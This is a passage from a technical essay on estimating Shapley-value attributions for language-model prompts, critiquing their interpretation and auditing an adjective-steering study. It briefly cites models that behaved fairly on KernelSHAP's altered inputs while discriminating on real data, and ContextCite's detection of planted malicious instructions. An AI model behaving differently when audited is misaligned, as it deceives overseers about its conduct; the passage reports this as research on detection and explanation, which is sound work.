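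A smaller setting uses 2,688 calls for 974 to 1,992 words, or 1.3 to 2.8 calls per word. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX often beat linear models even with so few calls. But when Butler and colleagues tested SPEX with 8n log₂ n calls, it outperformed a sparse linear model at finding influential players only on the film reviews.

ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. On average, its R² was 15% to 25% higher than a sparse linear model's. The smallest budget in these tests was 2n log₂ n calls, where n is the number of words or tokens in the input. That is about 4,100 to 9,200 calls for reviews of 256 to 512 words. By the same formula, a 1,000-token prompt would need about 20,000 calls and a 2,000-token prompt about 44,000.

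### ContextCite and CAMAB: one call per player or fewer

ContextCite works with fewer model calls because it assumes that only a few passages matter and that their effects add up. It fits a linear model with a penalty that sets most scores to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example with 98 sentences about Antarctica and 32 model calls, about one for every three sentences. The example is close to ideal for the method because two sentences accounted for most of the response, and removing both had nearly the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

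The ContextCite paper also tested budgets of 32 to 256 calls on up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks. It measured how much the response's log-probability fell when the highest-scoring sentences were removed, and how well the scores predicted which random subsets of sentences would make the response more likely. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives, including leave-one-out. In a separate test with malicious instructions planted in the text, ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time. These results suggest that a dominant passage can be found with very few calls.

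Bandit methods use the results of earlier calls to decide which coalition to try next. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) presents CAMAB, which also treats the payoff as a sum of separate effects. CAMAB keeps a probability distribution for each passage's score. Each round, it draws a score for each passage from these distributions, shows the model the passages whose drawn scores are positive, and uses the payoff to update the distributions. Passages with clearly positive scores stay in the prompt, while uncertain ones appear in only some rounds.

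Pan and colleagues removed the top sentence and measured how similar the model's new answer was to the original, so lower values are better. The results for HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | 20 calls | 40 calls | 60 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 0.525 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| SHAP | 0.668 | 0.562 | 0.527 |
| ContextCite | 0.605 | 0.601 | 0.598 |

CAMAB had a clear advantage at 20 calls, but SHAP had nearly caught up by 60. On news summaries, the two were almost equal at 40 calls. The comparison with ContextCite is less direct because it used a different payoff.

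Another test used 200 HotpotQA questions with at most 40 sentences each, so 40 calls allowed at least one per sentence. CAMAB's top-ranked sentence was one that people had marked as necessary for the answer in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for SHAP. Pan and colleagues warn that CAMAB's search can settle on a poor solution, and that broader exploration may work better when calls are plentiful. A passage that scores low early may rarely appear again, so the search can miss an interaction that would have raised its score.

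### Predicting responses and recovering Shapley values

The experiments with SPEX, ProxySPEX, ContextCite and CAMAB tested how well scores predict the response to a shortened prompt, how much the response changes when top-ranked players are removed, or whether the scores match human judgments. They did not measure the error in Shapley values. Leverage SHAP, PolySHAP and OddSHAP were compared with known Shapley values, but not on long prompts.

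Shapley values can be exact and still predict payoffs badly. Suppose a prompt has ten words and any one of them is enough to raise the payoff from 0 to 1. Each word's Shapley value is 0.1. A random coalition keeps about five words, so adding their values predicts a payoff of about 0.5, but the payoff is 1 in all but one of the 1,024 coalitions. The R² of these predictions is about −280. The best linear prediction has a constant of 0.99 and adds only 0.002 for each word kept.

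KernelSHAP's score of −17.31 on long reviews therefore doesn't prove that its Shapley estimates were wrong. Kang and colleagues consider the low scores unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the full prompt's payoff, not to predict the payoffs of random subsets.

A fitted model can predict payoffs well and still give inaccurate Shapley values. When each of 1,000 tokens has an even chance of being kept, nearly all coalitions contain between 450 and 550 tokens, but these sizes have only about 10% of the weight in a Shapley value. The model can predict payoffs well at these sizes but poorly for nearly empty or nearly complete prompts. It can also have a high R² if it estimates a few large effects correctly but sets hundreds of small ones to zero.

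The successes at about one call per player therefore support using these methods to find influential passages, but they don't show that the methods can recover Shapley values for a long prompt with that few calls.

### Errors that more calls don't remove

The estimators also differ in what happens as the budget grows:

| Method | Result with more and more calls |
|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP, PolySHAP, RegressionMSR | Converges to the Shapley values |
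| OddSHAP | Converges to the Shapley values, but uses uncorrected trees below ten calls per player |
| SPEX, ProxySPEX | Stays biased if the fitted model misses interactions that affect the Shapley values |
| ContextCite | Approaches the Banzhaf values if the penalty also shrinks |
| CAMAB | Can stay biased when effects don't add up, depending on the coalitions it chooses |

ContextCite approaches the Banzhaf values, as TokenSHAP does with exhaustive sampling, because it gives every subset of passages the same chance of selection.

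Convergence matters less when calls are scarce, because a biased estimate with little noise can be closer to the Shapley values than a noisy unbiased one. This may explain ProxySPEX's advantage over KernelSHAP below five calls per player. However, the spread between repeated runs doesn't measure the bias.

Amortised explainers learn from earlier inputs to predict the Shapley values of a new one, and some need no further calls to the model being explained. Yang and colleagues developed such an explainer for text classification in the work that also tested the stability of KernelSHAP on BERT. Preparing the training data can take millions of calls. Estimating Shapley values for 1,000 prompts at 10,000 calls each would take ten million, which makes sense only for someone who expects to explain many similar prompts. If a new prompt is unlike the training prompts, the predictions may be wrong,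 and a deterministic explainer will repeat the same error on every run.

Sparse methods can also look more stable than they are. If two runs each give 990 of 1,000 tokens a score of zero, they agree on at least 980 scores even if their top ten tokens are entirely different.

A better check is to estimate the credits of the top few tokens again, each from its own random orders, as StableSHAP does. This takes two calls per order, however long the prompt is, so 2,000 calls are enough to check five tokens with 200 orders each. If a token's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.6, as they do for the 200-dollar price in the flight question, the standard error is about 0.04. The check can show that a token's score is much too high, but not that the first method missed an important token.

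## Would exact Shapley values show what drove the output?

Even if a user could evaluate every coalition and compute the exact Shapley value of each word, the word with the largest value might not be the one that drove the answer. Saying that a word drove an answer usually means that the answer would have been different without it, and exact Shapley values don't show whether it would have been. An example with two players shows why.

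### The same credit in opposite situations

A prompt asks when a train leaves and includes two sentences of information. These two sentences are the players, the question is always present, and the payoff is 1 if the model gives the right time and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose both sentences state that the train leaves at 9:40. Either one is enough, so v(a) = v(b) = v(ab) = 1. The sentence added first gets the full credit of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/2, although removing either one alone leaves v at 1.

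Now suppose one sentence states that a bus leaves at 9:20, and the other that the train leaves 20 minutes after the bus. The model needs both to answer, so v(a) = v(b) = 0 and v(ab) = 1. Whichever sentence is added last raises the value from 0 to 1, so each again has a Shapley value of 1/2. But in this case, removing either one lowers the value from 1 to 0.

| Situation | Effect of a sentence alone | Effect of removing it | Shapley value |
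|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence suffices | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The answer needs both | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each adds half, with no interaction | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two games differ only in the payoffs of a alone and b alone. Those two coalitions are complements, so the games differ only in the even part of the payoff, which does not affect Shapley values. An attribution loses far more information in larger games. With ten players, it reduces 1,023 payoffs to ten numbers, and infinitely many games share those ten numbers.

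*TracLLM* (2025), which describes a method for tracing an output to texts in a long prompt, calls the two situations the existence game and the unanimity game. It proves that a text involved in either one gets a positive Shapley value. Positive credit is therefore a good reason to look at a text, but it doesn't show which situation applies.

Repetition also lowers the credit of each copy. If k sentences state the same sufficient fact, each gets 1/k of the credit, so each copy of a fact repeated ten times can rank below a detail that matters much less. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports a similar split for ContextCite, which doesn't compute Shapley values. Of the 157 facts tested from long documents, 59 had copies elsewhere in the input. The copies of a fact together received about as much credit as a fact that appeared only once.

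The sign of the difference between a sentence's Shapley value and the effect of removing it doesn't reliably show whether sentences are redundant or both needed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns of this for a closely related measure. In the train example, the Shapley value is larger when the sentences are redundant and smaller when both are needed. But suppose two redundant sentences both mislead the model, so that v(a) = v(b) = v(ab) = −1. Each has a Shapley value of −1/2 and a removal effect of 0, so the Shapley value is smaller even though the sentences are redundant.

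### Three effects of one word

With more players, most of a Shapley value comes from contexts between "alone" and "complete". If Δ_i(k) is the average change when player i joins k randomly chosen others, then

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Delta_i(k)$$

The first term is the effect of the player alone, and the last is its leave-one-out effect.

Mohammadi reports both effects beside the Shapley value. The table shows them in log-odds for Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question. Positive numbers favour "A".

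| Player | Effect alone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| 5 hours | 0.25 | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| 350 dollars | −0.25 | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| 2 hours | 0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the instruction | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.12 | −0.72 | −3.06 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.69 | 0.44 | −1.13 |

The 200-dollar price adds an average of only about 0.15 across the 47 coalition sizes between the two extremes, so removing it from the complete question moves the answer by about ten times its Shapley value. "B." has the largest Shapley value, but removing either "or" or the two-hour travel time has a larger effect than removing "B.". The "A" in the instruction has a Shapley value that points towards "A", but in the complete question it pushes the answer towards "B".

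A model can make considerable use of the prices and travel times even when they receive little credit. Their median share of Muse Glimmer's credit was 8.6% across the sixteen flight questions. In ten of those questions, one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other. All four of Mohammadi's models chose the better flight in all ten, each time with a probability above 0.9.

The gap was even larger when Mohammadi put the sentence "You are a consumer" before the question. Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.562, yet the sentence received about 1% of the credit. Mohammadi concludes that such a description changes how the model responds to the flights. Shapley's rule divides such a joint effect among all the words involved, so the sentence that triggered it can receive very little credit.

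### Compared with what?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) interprets Shapley credits as answers to the question "Why this output rather than the reference output?" It cites research showing that people explain events by contrast with something they might have expected instead. When the reference output is the model's answer to a page of underscores, few people would have expected it. Someone reading the flight result probably wants to know why the model preferred one flight to the other.

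Changing the contrast can change the measured effect a lot. In the complete flight question, replacing the 200-dollar price with an underscore lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds for "A" by 1.88, while replacing it with 350 dollars lowered them by 3.25. Replacing it with 199 dollars would probably have barely changed them. All three comparisons are legitimate, and no single one defines the effect of the price.

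Replacing absent words with underscores also means that the game includes many prompts nobody would write. When the "B." from the instruction was the only word among the underscores, it moved the log-odds by 4.94, more than twice its effect in the complete question. This is probably because the model had little else to respond to. Mohammadi describes a model's response to heavily masked text as an extrapolation.

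Kumar and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, because a model's behaviour on strange inputs can then determine the explanation of its behaviour on normal ones. They cite an experiment by Slack and others in which KernelSHAP's explanations made biased models look fair. The models discriminated against a protected group on realistic data but behaved differently on the altered inputs that KernelSHAP creates.

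Broken prompts are a concern even without such deception by the language model. Mohammadi's check with other placeholders offers only limited reassurance, because empty strings and random tokens leave the prompt just as broken.

One remedy is to fill the gaps with text that is likely given the words that remain. This makes the prompts more natural, but it can give credit to inputs that the model ignores. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates this with a linear model of two correlated inputs. Suppose both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the model returns the second one. If both inputs equal 1, filling in likely values gives the second input a credit of 0.6 and the first a credit of 0.4, because the first helps predict the second. Likewise, a word in a prompt could get credit for helping the filling procedure guess a missing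 neighbour.

### Do the axioms establish importance?

A common argument for Shapley values runs as follows:

1. Any reasonable measure of importance satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and linearity.
2. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.
3. Therefore, the Shapley value measures importance.

In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen and colleagues use this argument to justify ranking a prompt's sentences by Shapley value. They call the axioms minimal requirements for any reasonable ranking method.

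Kumar and colleagues accept the uniqueness theorem but deny that importance has to satisfy the axioms. They mainly object to linearity, which concerns the sum of two games. Without linearity, other rules are possible, such as giving null players nothing and dividing the total equally among everyone else. In the original three-player game, a, b and c would each get 4/3 instead of their Shapley values of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Nobody recommends this rule, but it satisfies the other three axioms, so the Shapley value's uniqueness depends on linearity. Kumar and colleagues see a good reason for linearity when a model adds up separate effects, and much less reason when it doesn't.

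They give the example of a model that multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. The expected output is zero unless every input is known, so all inputs receive equal credit, whatever their values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets a credit of 1/2. But raising the first input by 1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 10.

The axioms also don't guarantee good decisions about what to keep in a prompt. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, worth 1, and a third independently adds 0.6. Their Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If only one sentence fits, the third ranks highest, although either of the others alone would be worth 1.

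Kumar and colleagues also use an example from the philosophy of explanation, in which a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature as the cause, because every long-winged beetle needs it, whereas either mutation would do. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing credit among the causes misses this distinction. That is true if the beetle has one mutation, because the temperature and the mutation then get 1/2 each. If it has both, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the Shapley values do favour the indispensable cause.

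Defenders can reply that the axioms were meant to settle how to divide a total, and that they do this well. Mohammadi makes roughly this narrower claim. He says the axioms fix the division once a user has stated the players, the reference and the scale, and he reports the other two effects because the division doesn't reveal them.

Another reply connects Shapley values to statistical tests. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, 2023) proves for binary classification that a feature's marginal contributions bound the expected p-values of tests for whether it matters in particular contexts. The Shapley value gives an upper bound on the expected p-value of a single overall test. These results support some claims about importance without relying on the axioms alone. But rejecting the overall hypothesis of no effect shows only that the feature matters in some context, which may not be the complete prompt.

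### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a set of features as sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. It defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without making the set insufficient, and as irrelevant otherwise. The paper requires a measure of importance to give irrelevant features a value of zero and never rank them above relevant ones. It then constructs functions whose exact Shapley values break these rules.

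A later paper by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, includes an example with only two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input in the first row, fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. The payoff of a coalition is the average output over all values of the absent features. This is 0.75 for the empty coalition, 1 for feature 1 alone, 1.25 for feature 2 alone and 1 for both. Feature 1 raises the payoff by 0.25 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is added last, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 has a Shapley value of 0.25.

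The irrelevant feature still ranks first if we set absent features to 0 instead of averaging over their values, much as masking a prompt replaces words with a placeholder. Feature 1 then gets 0.5, and feature 2, the irrelevant one, gets 1.

The calculations are correct, so the dispute is about the definition and the requirement. Feature 2 can't change the output while feature 1 equals 1, but it changes the output by 2 when feature 1 equals 0. It therefore isn't a null player, and a method that averages over both contexts should give it some credit. Huang and Marques-Silva would answer that the user asked about this prediction, in which feature 1 equals 1. That answer is fair if the user wants to know what guarantees the prediction, but weaker if they want to know what the model responds to more generally.

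Their definition is also hard to apply to language models. If any text may replace the missing words, some replacement will probably change the answer unless nearly the whole prompt is fixed, so almost every word counts as relevant. Allowing only one placeholder avoids this problem, but checking whether a set of words is sufficient can still take an enormous number of calls. For payoffs such as log-odds, the user must also choose how large a change counts as a different output.

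It is unclear how often the problem occurs. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function for which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. They also derive lower bounds on the number of problematic functions. With ten features, at least about 10^74 of the roughly 10^308 possible functions rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for some input. They describe these bounds as loose, so the true number may be far higher. However, the proof doesn't show that language models behave like these functions.

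In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue for keeping Shapley's formula but changing the payoff. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, a coalition's payoff is 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. This gives feature 1 all the credit in the two-feature example. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's across eleven datasets, using a scale from 0 to 1 that emphasises the top features. The average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to about zero for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

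The new payoff ensures that only relevant features get credit, but it doesn't distinguish the two train prompts. Either sentence is sufficient alone in the prompt where both state the departure time, while only the pair is sufficient in the prompt where the model needs both. In each prompt the new payoffs are the same as the old ones, so each sentence still gets 1/2.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

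Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. In their task, a user sees the attribution for one input and wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves slightly, by at most δ in either direction, while the others stay fixed. The user must choose between two hypotheses using only the attribution. Each hypothesis specifies the output at every point in that range.

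The theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, which means that the credits add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs.
- The method is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of δ.
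- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either hypothesis with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

SHAP satisfies the conditions on the method, and neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the one on the models. Under these conditions, any decision rule based on the attribution has

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Specificity is a rule's lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis across all models where that hypothesis is true. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis across all models where the second is true. A coin toss has 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee better results than that.

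A model with one feature shows why. Let the reference be 0, with an output of 0, and the input be 1, with an output of 1. Completeness then requires the feature's credit to be 1. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 and keep rising past the input. Another's might rise to 2 halfway and be falling when it reaches 1 at the input. The feature gets the same credit in both models, but increasing it slightly from the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

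The guarantee concerns the worst case, and real models might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For one simple family of random curves, they proved that the sign of the credit gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on tabular data and images, and tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP's results were close to guessing. Simpler methods based only on small changes did better on some of the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images.

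The theorem doesn't apply directly to a masked prompt, because a word is either present or absent and can't change slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but a masked word has only two. A similar result does hold for removing a word. In a prompt of n words, the effect of removing one word from the full prompt has a weight of only 1/n in that word's Shapley value, and the other terms can offset it. If the prompt has at least two words, a word's Shapley value is therefore compatible with any effect of removing it, unless something else is known about the payoffs.

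With real models, we often have other information. If interactions are weak, a word's Shapley value and its leave-one-out effect are nearly equal. In Mohammadi's games with small edits to the questions, an edit's Shapley value usually, but not always, had the same sign as its effect alone and its effect when removed. So a high Shapley value is some evidence of what removing a word would do, but not proof. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then testing the model's response directly, which takes very few calls for one word in a prompt.

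### What the average does measure

These objections don't make the Shapley value meaningless. It has an exact causal interpretation, which one can describe as an experiment:

1. Pick a number from 0 to n − 1, with equal chances.
2. Show the model that many of the other words, chosen at random, and record the payoff.
3. Restore the word in question and record the payoff again.

The word's Shapley value is the average change in payoff over many repetitions. The experimenter sets the input directly, so nothing else can explain the difference between the two payoffs. The Shapley value is therefore an average causal effect over a stated set of altered prompts.

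Rozenfeld makes the general version of this argument, building on work by Janzing and others. Replacing absent features while ignoring their correlations is equivalent to a causal intervention on the model's inputs. He regards the strange inputs this creates as a practical problem that depends on the data and the model, but he argues that filling in likely values builds a mistaken causal assumption into the method. The causal interpretation covers only how the model responds to its input, not whether prices influence real travellers.

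For some purposes, the average is close to what people want. For example, equal shares are a sensible way to pay two websites that supply the same fact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues for equal credit in teams of AI agents where every agent has a clone that can do its work.

The average is less useful for explaining one answer, even when every altered prompt is a normal question. Mohammadi added the word "only" before the 200-dollar price, a familiar way to make a price look small. In the original flight question, this raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, or by about 0.37 log-odds, making it the more likely choice. He then tested the word in all 1,024 wordings that ten small edits could produce. It raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and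 made no difference in 248. Its exact Shapley value of 0.03 is a correct average over the wordings, but someone who wants to know whether "only" changed the answer to the original question needs the 0.37 change measured in that question.

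## Which claims can an attribution from a small budget support?

The number of model calls needed to support a claim depends on the claim. Testing whether "only" changed the answer to the original flight question takes two prompts, while measuring its average effect over all 1,024 wordings takes 2,048. The claim people most often want to make is among those that need the fewest calls. The table assumes a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

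| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can 500 calls supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| This piece, named in advance, has a large average effect | Its average change in payoff across random contexts, with a standard error | Yes |
| Piece A matters more than piece B | The difference between their credits, with its own standard error | Yes, unless the gap is small |
| These are the top k pieces | Every chosen piece ahead of every other piece | For a few passages with clear gaps, but not for tokens |
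| This piece had no influence | An upper limit on its effect in every context that matters | Only a limit for typical contexts |
| The model answered because of this piece | A different answer after removing or rewording the piece in the complete prompt | Yes, often with fewer than 50 calls |

### One named piece, or two

Estimating the credit of a single piece takes two calls per random context, so 500 calls cover 250 contexts. The 200-dollar price's credit of 0.19 would then be about five standard errors from zero, but it would be indistinguishable from zero with 1,000 calls spread over all 49 players.

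Comparing two pieces also takes two calls per context. The difference between their Shapley values is

$$\phi_a-\phi_b=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=k}\left[v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S\cup\{b\})\right]$$

where S contains neither a nor b. One picks a number k from 0 to n − 2, shows the model k other pieces at random, and asks once with a added and once with b added. In the original three-player game, the difference is 1 when the two players are alone and 0 when c is present. The average is 0.5, which matches the exact values of 2 and 1.5.

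No prompt in this comparison contains both pieces, so their joint effect can't add noise. In the three-player game, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 2.2 from subtracting the two credits within each random order. If the standard deviation on a real prompt were 1 log-odds unit, 250 comparisons would distinguish two pieces whose credits differ by about 0.13.

### The top k

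A top-k claim requires many such comparisons at once, and 500 calls are too few for KernelSHAP to have a unique solution for 1,000 tokens. With 20 passages as players and the earlier residuals of 0.5 log-odds, 320 calls give each credit a standard error of about 0.075. A passage's credit must then exceed the next-ranked passage's by roughly 0.17 to pass a ranking test at a 10% error rate.

Goldwasser and Hooker describe a version of their test that doesn't require the user to choose k beforehand. It checks whether the top-ranked feature beats all the others, then whether the second beats all those below it, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The result is the number of ranks that pass, which can be zero.

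### No influence

A score of zero supports very few claims by itself, because the estimator may never have tested that piece of the prompt, a sparsity penalty may have removed it, or its positive and negative effects may have cancelled.

Direct sampling can limit how often a piece of the prompt matters. If removing the piece changes nothing in 250 random contexts, we can say with 95% confidence that it matters in fewer than about 1.2% of the contexts that the Shapley formula averages over. But on a prompt of 1,000 tokens, removing the piece from the complete prompt has only 0.1% of the weight in that average, so the 250 contexts would probably not include that case, and it needs a separate test.

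Even a correct finding of no influence doesn't show that a passage is irrelevant. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage that correctly says a function exists in an older version of a software library. The passage supports the answer, but if the model learned the same fact in training, removing the passage changes nothing. This shows that the answer didn't depend on the passage, but the passage may still be good evidence for it.

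### An audit of the adjective study

In *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), Malmqvist (2026) made nearly all these kinds of claims from a small budget per question. Malmqvist studied how 100 adjectives in the instructions, sampled at random from a list of common ones, affect a model's answers. Five models answered 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, five from each of its 57 subjects. For each question, KernelSHAP used 200 coalitions of adjectives, with a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, for a total of 57,000 calls per model.

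The total number of calls is large, but each question has only two calls per adjective. If the residuals on a question have a standard deviation of 0.4, the earlier formula gives each adjective a standard error of about 0.13 on that question. The 100 credits for a question must add up to −1, 0 or 1, so their average is between −0.01 and 0.01.

Averaging over 285 questions would remove most of this noise if the credits kept their signs. But Malmqvist ranks adjectives by their average absolute credit, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. If the noise were equal on all questions, an adjective with a real credit of 0.03 on every question would have an average absolute estimate less than 3% higher than an adjective with no effect. That difference is smaller than the variation of about 4.5% expected between adjectives by chance. With signs kept, the same credit of 0.03 would be about four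 standard errors from zero.

Malmqvist repeated the experiment for two models on 50 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge. The adjective rankings on the two benchmarks had a Spearman correlation of 0.002 for phi-3 and 0.019 for llama-3-70b. For each model, the two top-ten lists shared one adjective, the same as the average for two random lists. Malmqvist concludes that the influential adjectives are specific to each benchmark.

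Unreliable estimates would produce the same result. If two rankings have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, where a ranking's reliability is its correlation with an independent repeat of itself, then approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}\approx\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1r_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.05, even identical true rankings would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.05. With 100 adjectives, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.2. The study reports no reliabilities, so we can't tell from the near-zero correlations whether the adjectives' effects differ between benchmarks or the estimates were too noisy to reveal a shared ranking.

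The models also differed between the benchmarks. According to the study's reproduction guide, the ARC runs used compressed local copies. The MMLU runs appear to have used a hosting service, judging by the names of their result files.

### Does a long tail show real effects?

Malmqvist also reports that a few adjectives have a disproportionate share of the influence, and that this "long tail" appears in every model. For phi-3, the top ten of the 100 adjectives received 13.0% of the absolute credit on MMLU. Equal shares would give them 10%, but sorting noisy estimates always puts the top ten above that. The table shows the share they would get from normally distributed noise if no adjective had any effect, a comparison the study doesn't make.

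| Adjectives counted | Equal shares | Equal noise on 285 questions | Noise concentrated in about 20 questions | Reported for phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 5% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Top 10 | 10% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| Top 20 | 20% | 21.3% | 24.9% | 24.7% |

Concentrated noise is plausible because only questions whose answer changes between coalitions produce sampling error. The close match means that the shares are not evidence of especially powerful words. It doesn't prove that the adjectives had no effect on phi-3, since real effects of moderate size could give the same shares.

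For llama-3-70b on MMLU, by contrast, the top ten adjectives received 28.9% of the credit, far more than noise of this kind would give them. Part of the excess could come from failed regressions. With payoffs of 0 and 1, an exact Shapley value must lie between −1 and 1, yet the study's code includes an optional script for correcting estimates above 1,000. The guide has no figures on how often such values occurred. At its default setting, the script would leave an impossible estimate of 50 unchanged, and such an estimate on one question would add 0.18 to an adjective's average over 285 questions.

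### Testing the winners on the same data

Malmqvist tested whether the effects of each model's ten highest-ranked adjectives were real, with the same estimates used to rank them. All 50 tests were significant at p < 0.001, and Malmqvist cites them as evidence that 200 coalitions were enough for the adjectives with large effects.

Using the same data to choose a question and answer it is called double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated its effect on the highest of many noisy estimates. When there were no real differences, an ordinary 90% confidence interval around the highest estimate contained the true value in fewer than 1% of simulations. For 100 adjectives with no effect, the chance that the interval contains the true value would be 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The problem shrinks as real differences grow. When they were large, the interval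 contained the true value 89% of the time, because the same candidate nearly always had the highest estimate.

Widening the intervals to allow for 100 comparisons helps, but they are still less reliable when the wrong candidate wins. In another simulation with one real effect, the wider intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time in runs where the wrong candidate won. Neufeld and colleagues therefore recommend methods that stay accurate whichever candidate wins. The simplest is to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its effect with the rest.

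In the adjective study, how much it matters that adjectives were chosen by the absolute size of their credits depends on what the test compared with zero. The main text could mean signed credits. If so, and if the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, the selection doesn't bias the test, and 50 significant results would be strong evidence.

The reproduction guide, however, describes a test of whether the "impact" is greater than zero, and the study elsewhere uses "impact" to mean absolute credit. Absolute values are never negative, so that test would reject zero for almost any adjective. The Wilcoxon test that Malmqvist used gives p < 0.001 with as few as eleven nonzero estimates if all of them are positive.

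### Evidence for real effects

Some of the results are hard to explain by noise. The rankings for o3 and gpt-4o-mini, both from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.44. That is more than four standard errors from zero, which is too large to be chance even if it was the highest correlation among the ten possible pairs of models. Independent errors can only lower a correlation, so these two rankings must have had some reliability unless the two runs shared errors, for example by using the same random coalitions. But the comparison between benchmarks used phi-3 and llama-3-70b, so this correlation doesn't show that the rankings in that comparison were reliable.

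Malmqvist's follow-up provides better evidence. He took each model's top five adjectives and ran new prompts with only those five as players, using 100 coalitions per question. This left far fewer credits to estimate, and they were not estimated from the same runs used to choose the adjectives. The sampling error of an average over 285 questions should be below 0.01. For llama-3-70b, "sarcastic" had an average credit of −0.072 in the original prompt, −0.255 when the instruction came after the question, and −0.136 when the prompt asked for a sarcastic expert. An adjective that lowers accuracy this much in all three versions almost certainly has a real effect.

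For gpt-4o-mini, the corresponding credits for "academic" were −0.006, 0.009 and 0.003, which could all be noise. Malmqvist cites nine sign changes among 25 adjective-model pairs as evidence that asking for an expert persona changes how models process adjectives, but about twelve would be expected if every sign were random.

Malmqvist calls the analysis correlational and says that words such as "effect" refer to statistical associations. This caution is fair for mechanisms inside the models, but stricter than necessary for effects on the answers. Because the experiment inserts the adjectives itself, a precise estimate would be an average causal effect on the answers. The main ranking's limitation is the noise in its estimates.

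Repeating the run on each benchmark would settle whether the influence is specific to the benchmark. The repeats would use the same copy of phi-3 with new questions and new coalitions, and would take another 57,000 calls on MMLU and 10,000 on ARC. If the two rankings from each benchmark agreed well but rankings from different benchmarks still didn't, the influence would be specific to the benchmark. If the correlation between the two MMLU rankings were also near zero, the original comparison could not show whether the influence depends on the benchmark.

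Malmqvist released the credits for each question, so a first check may need no new model calls. One can split the 285 questions at random, rank the adjectives in each half and correlate the two rankings.

### Removing the piece from the complete prompt

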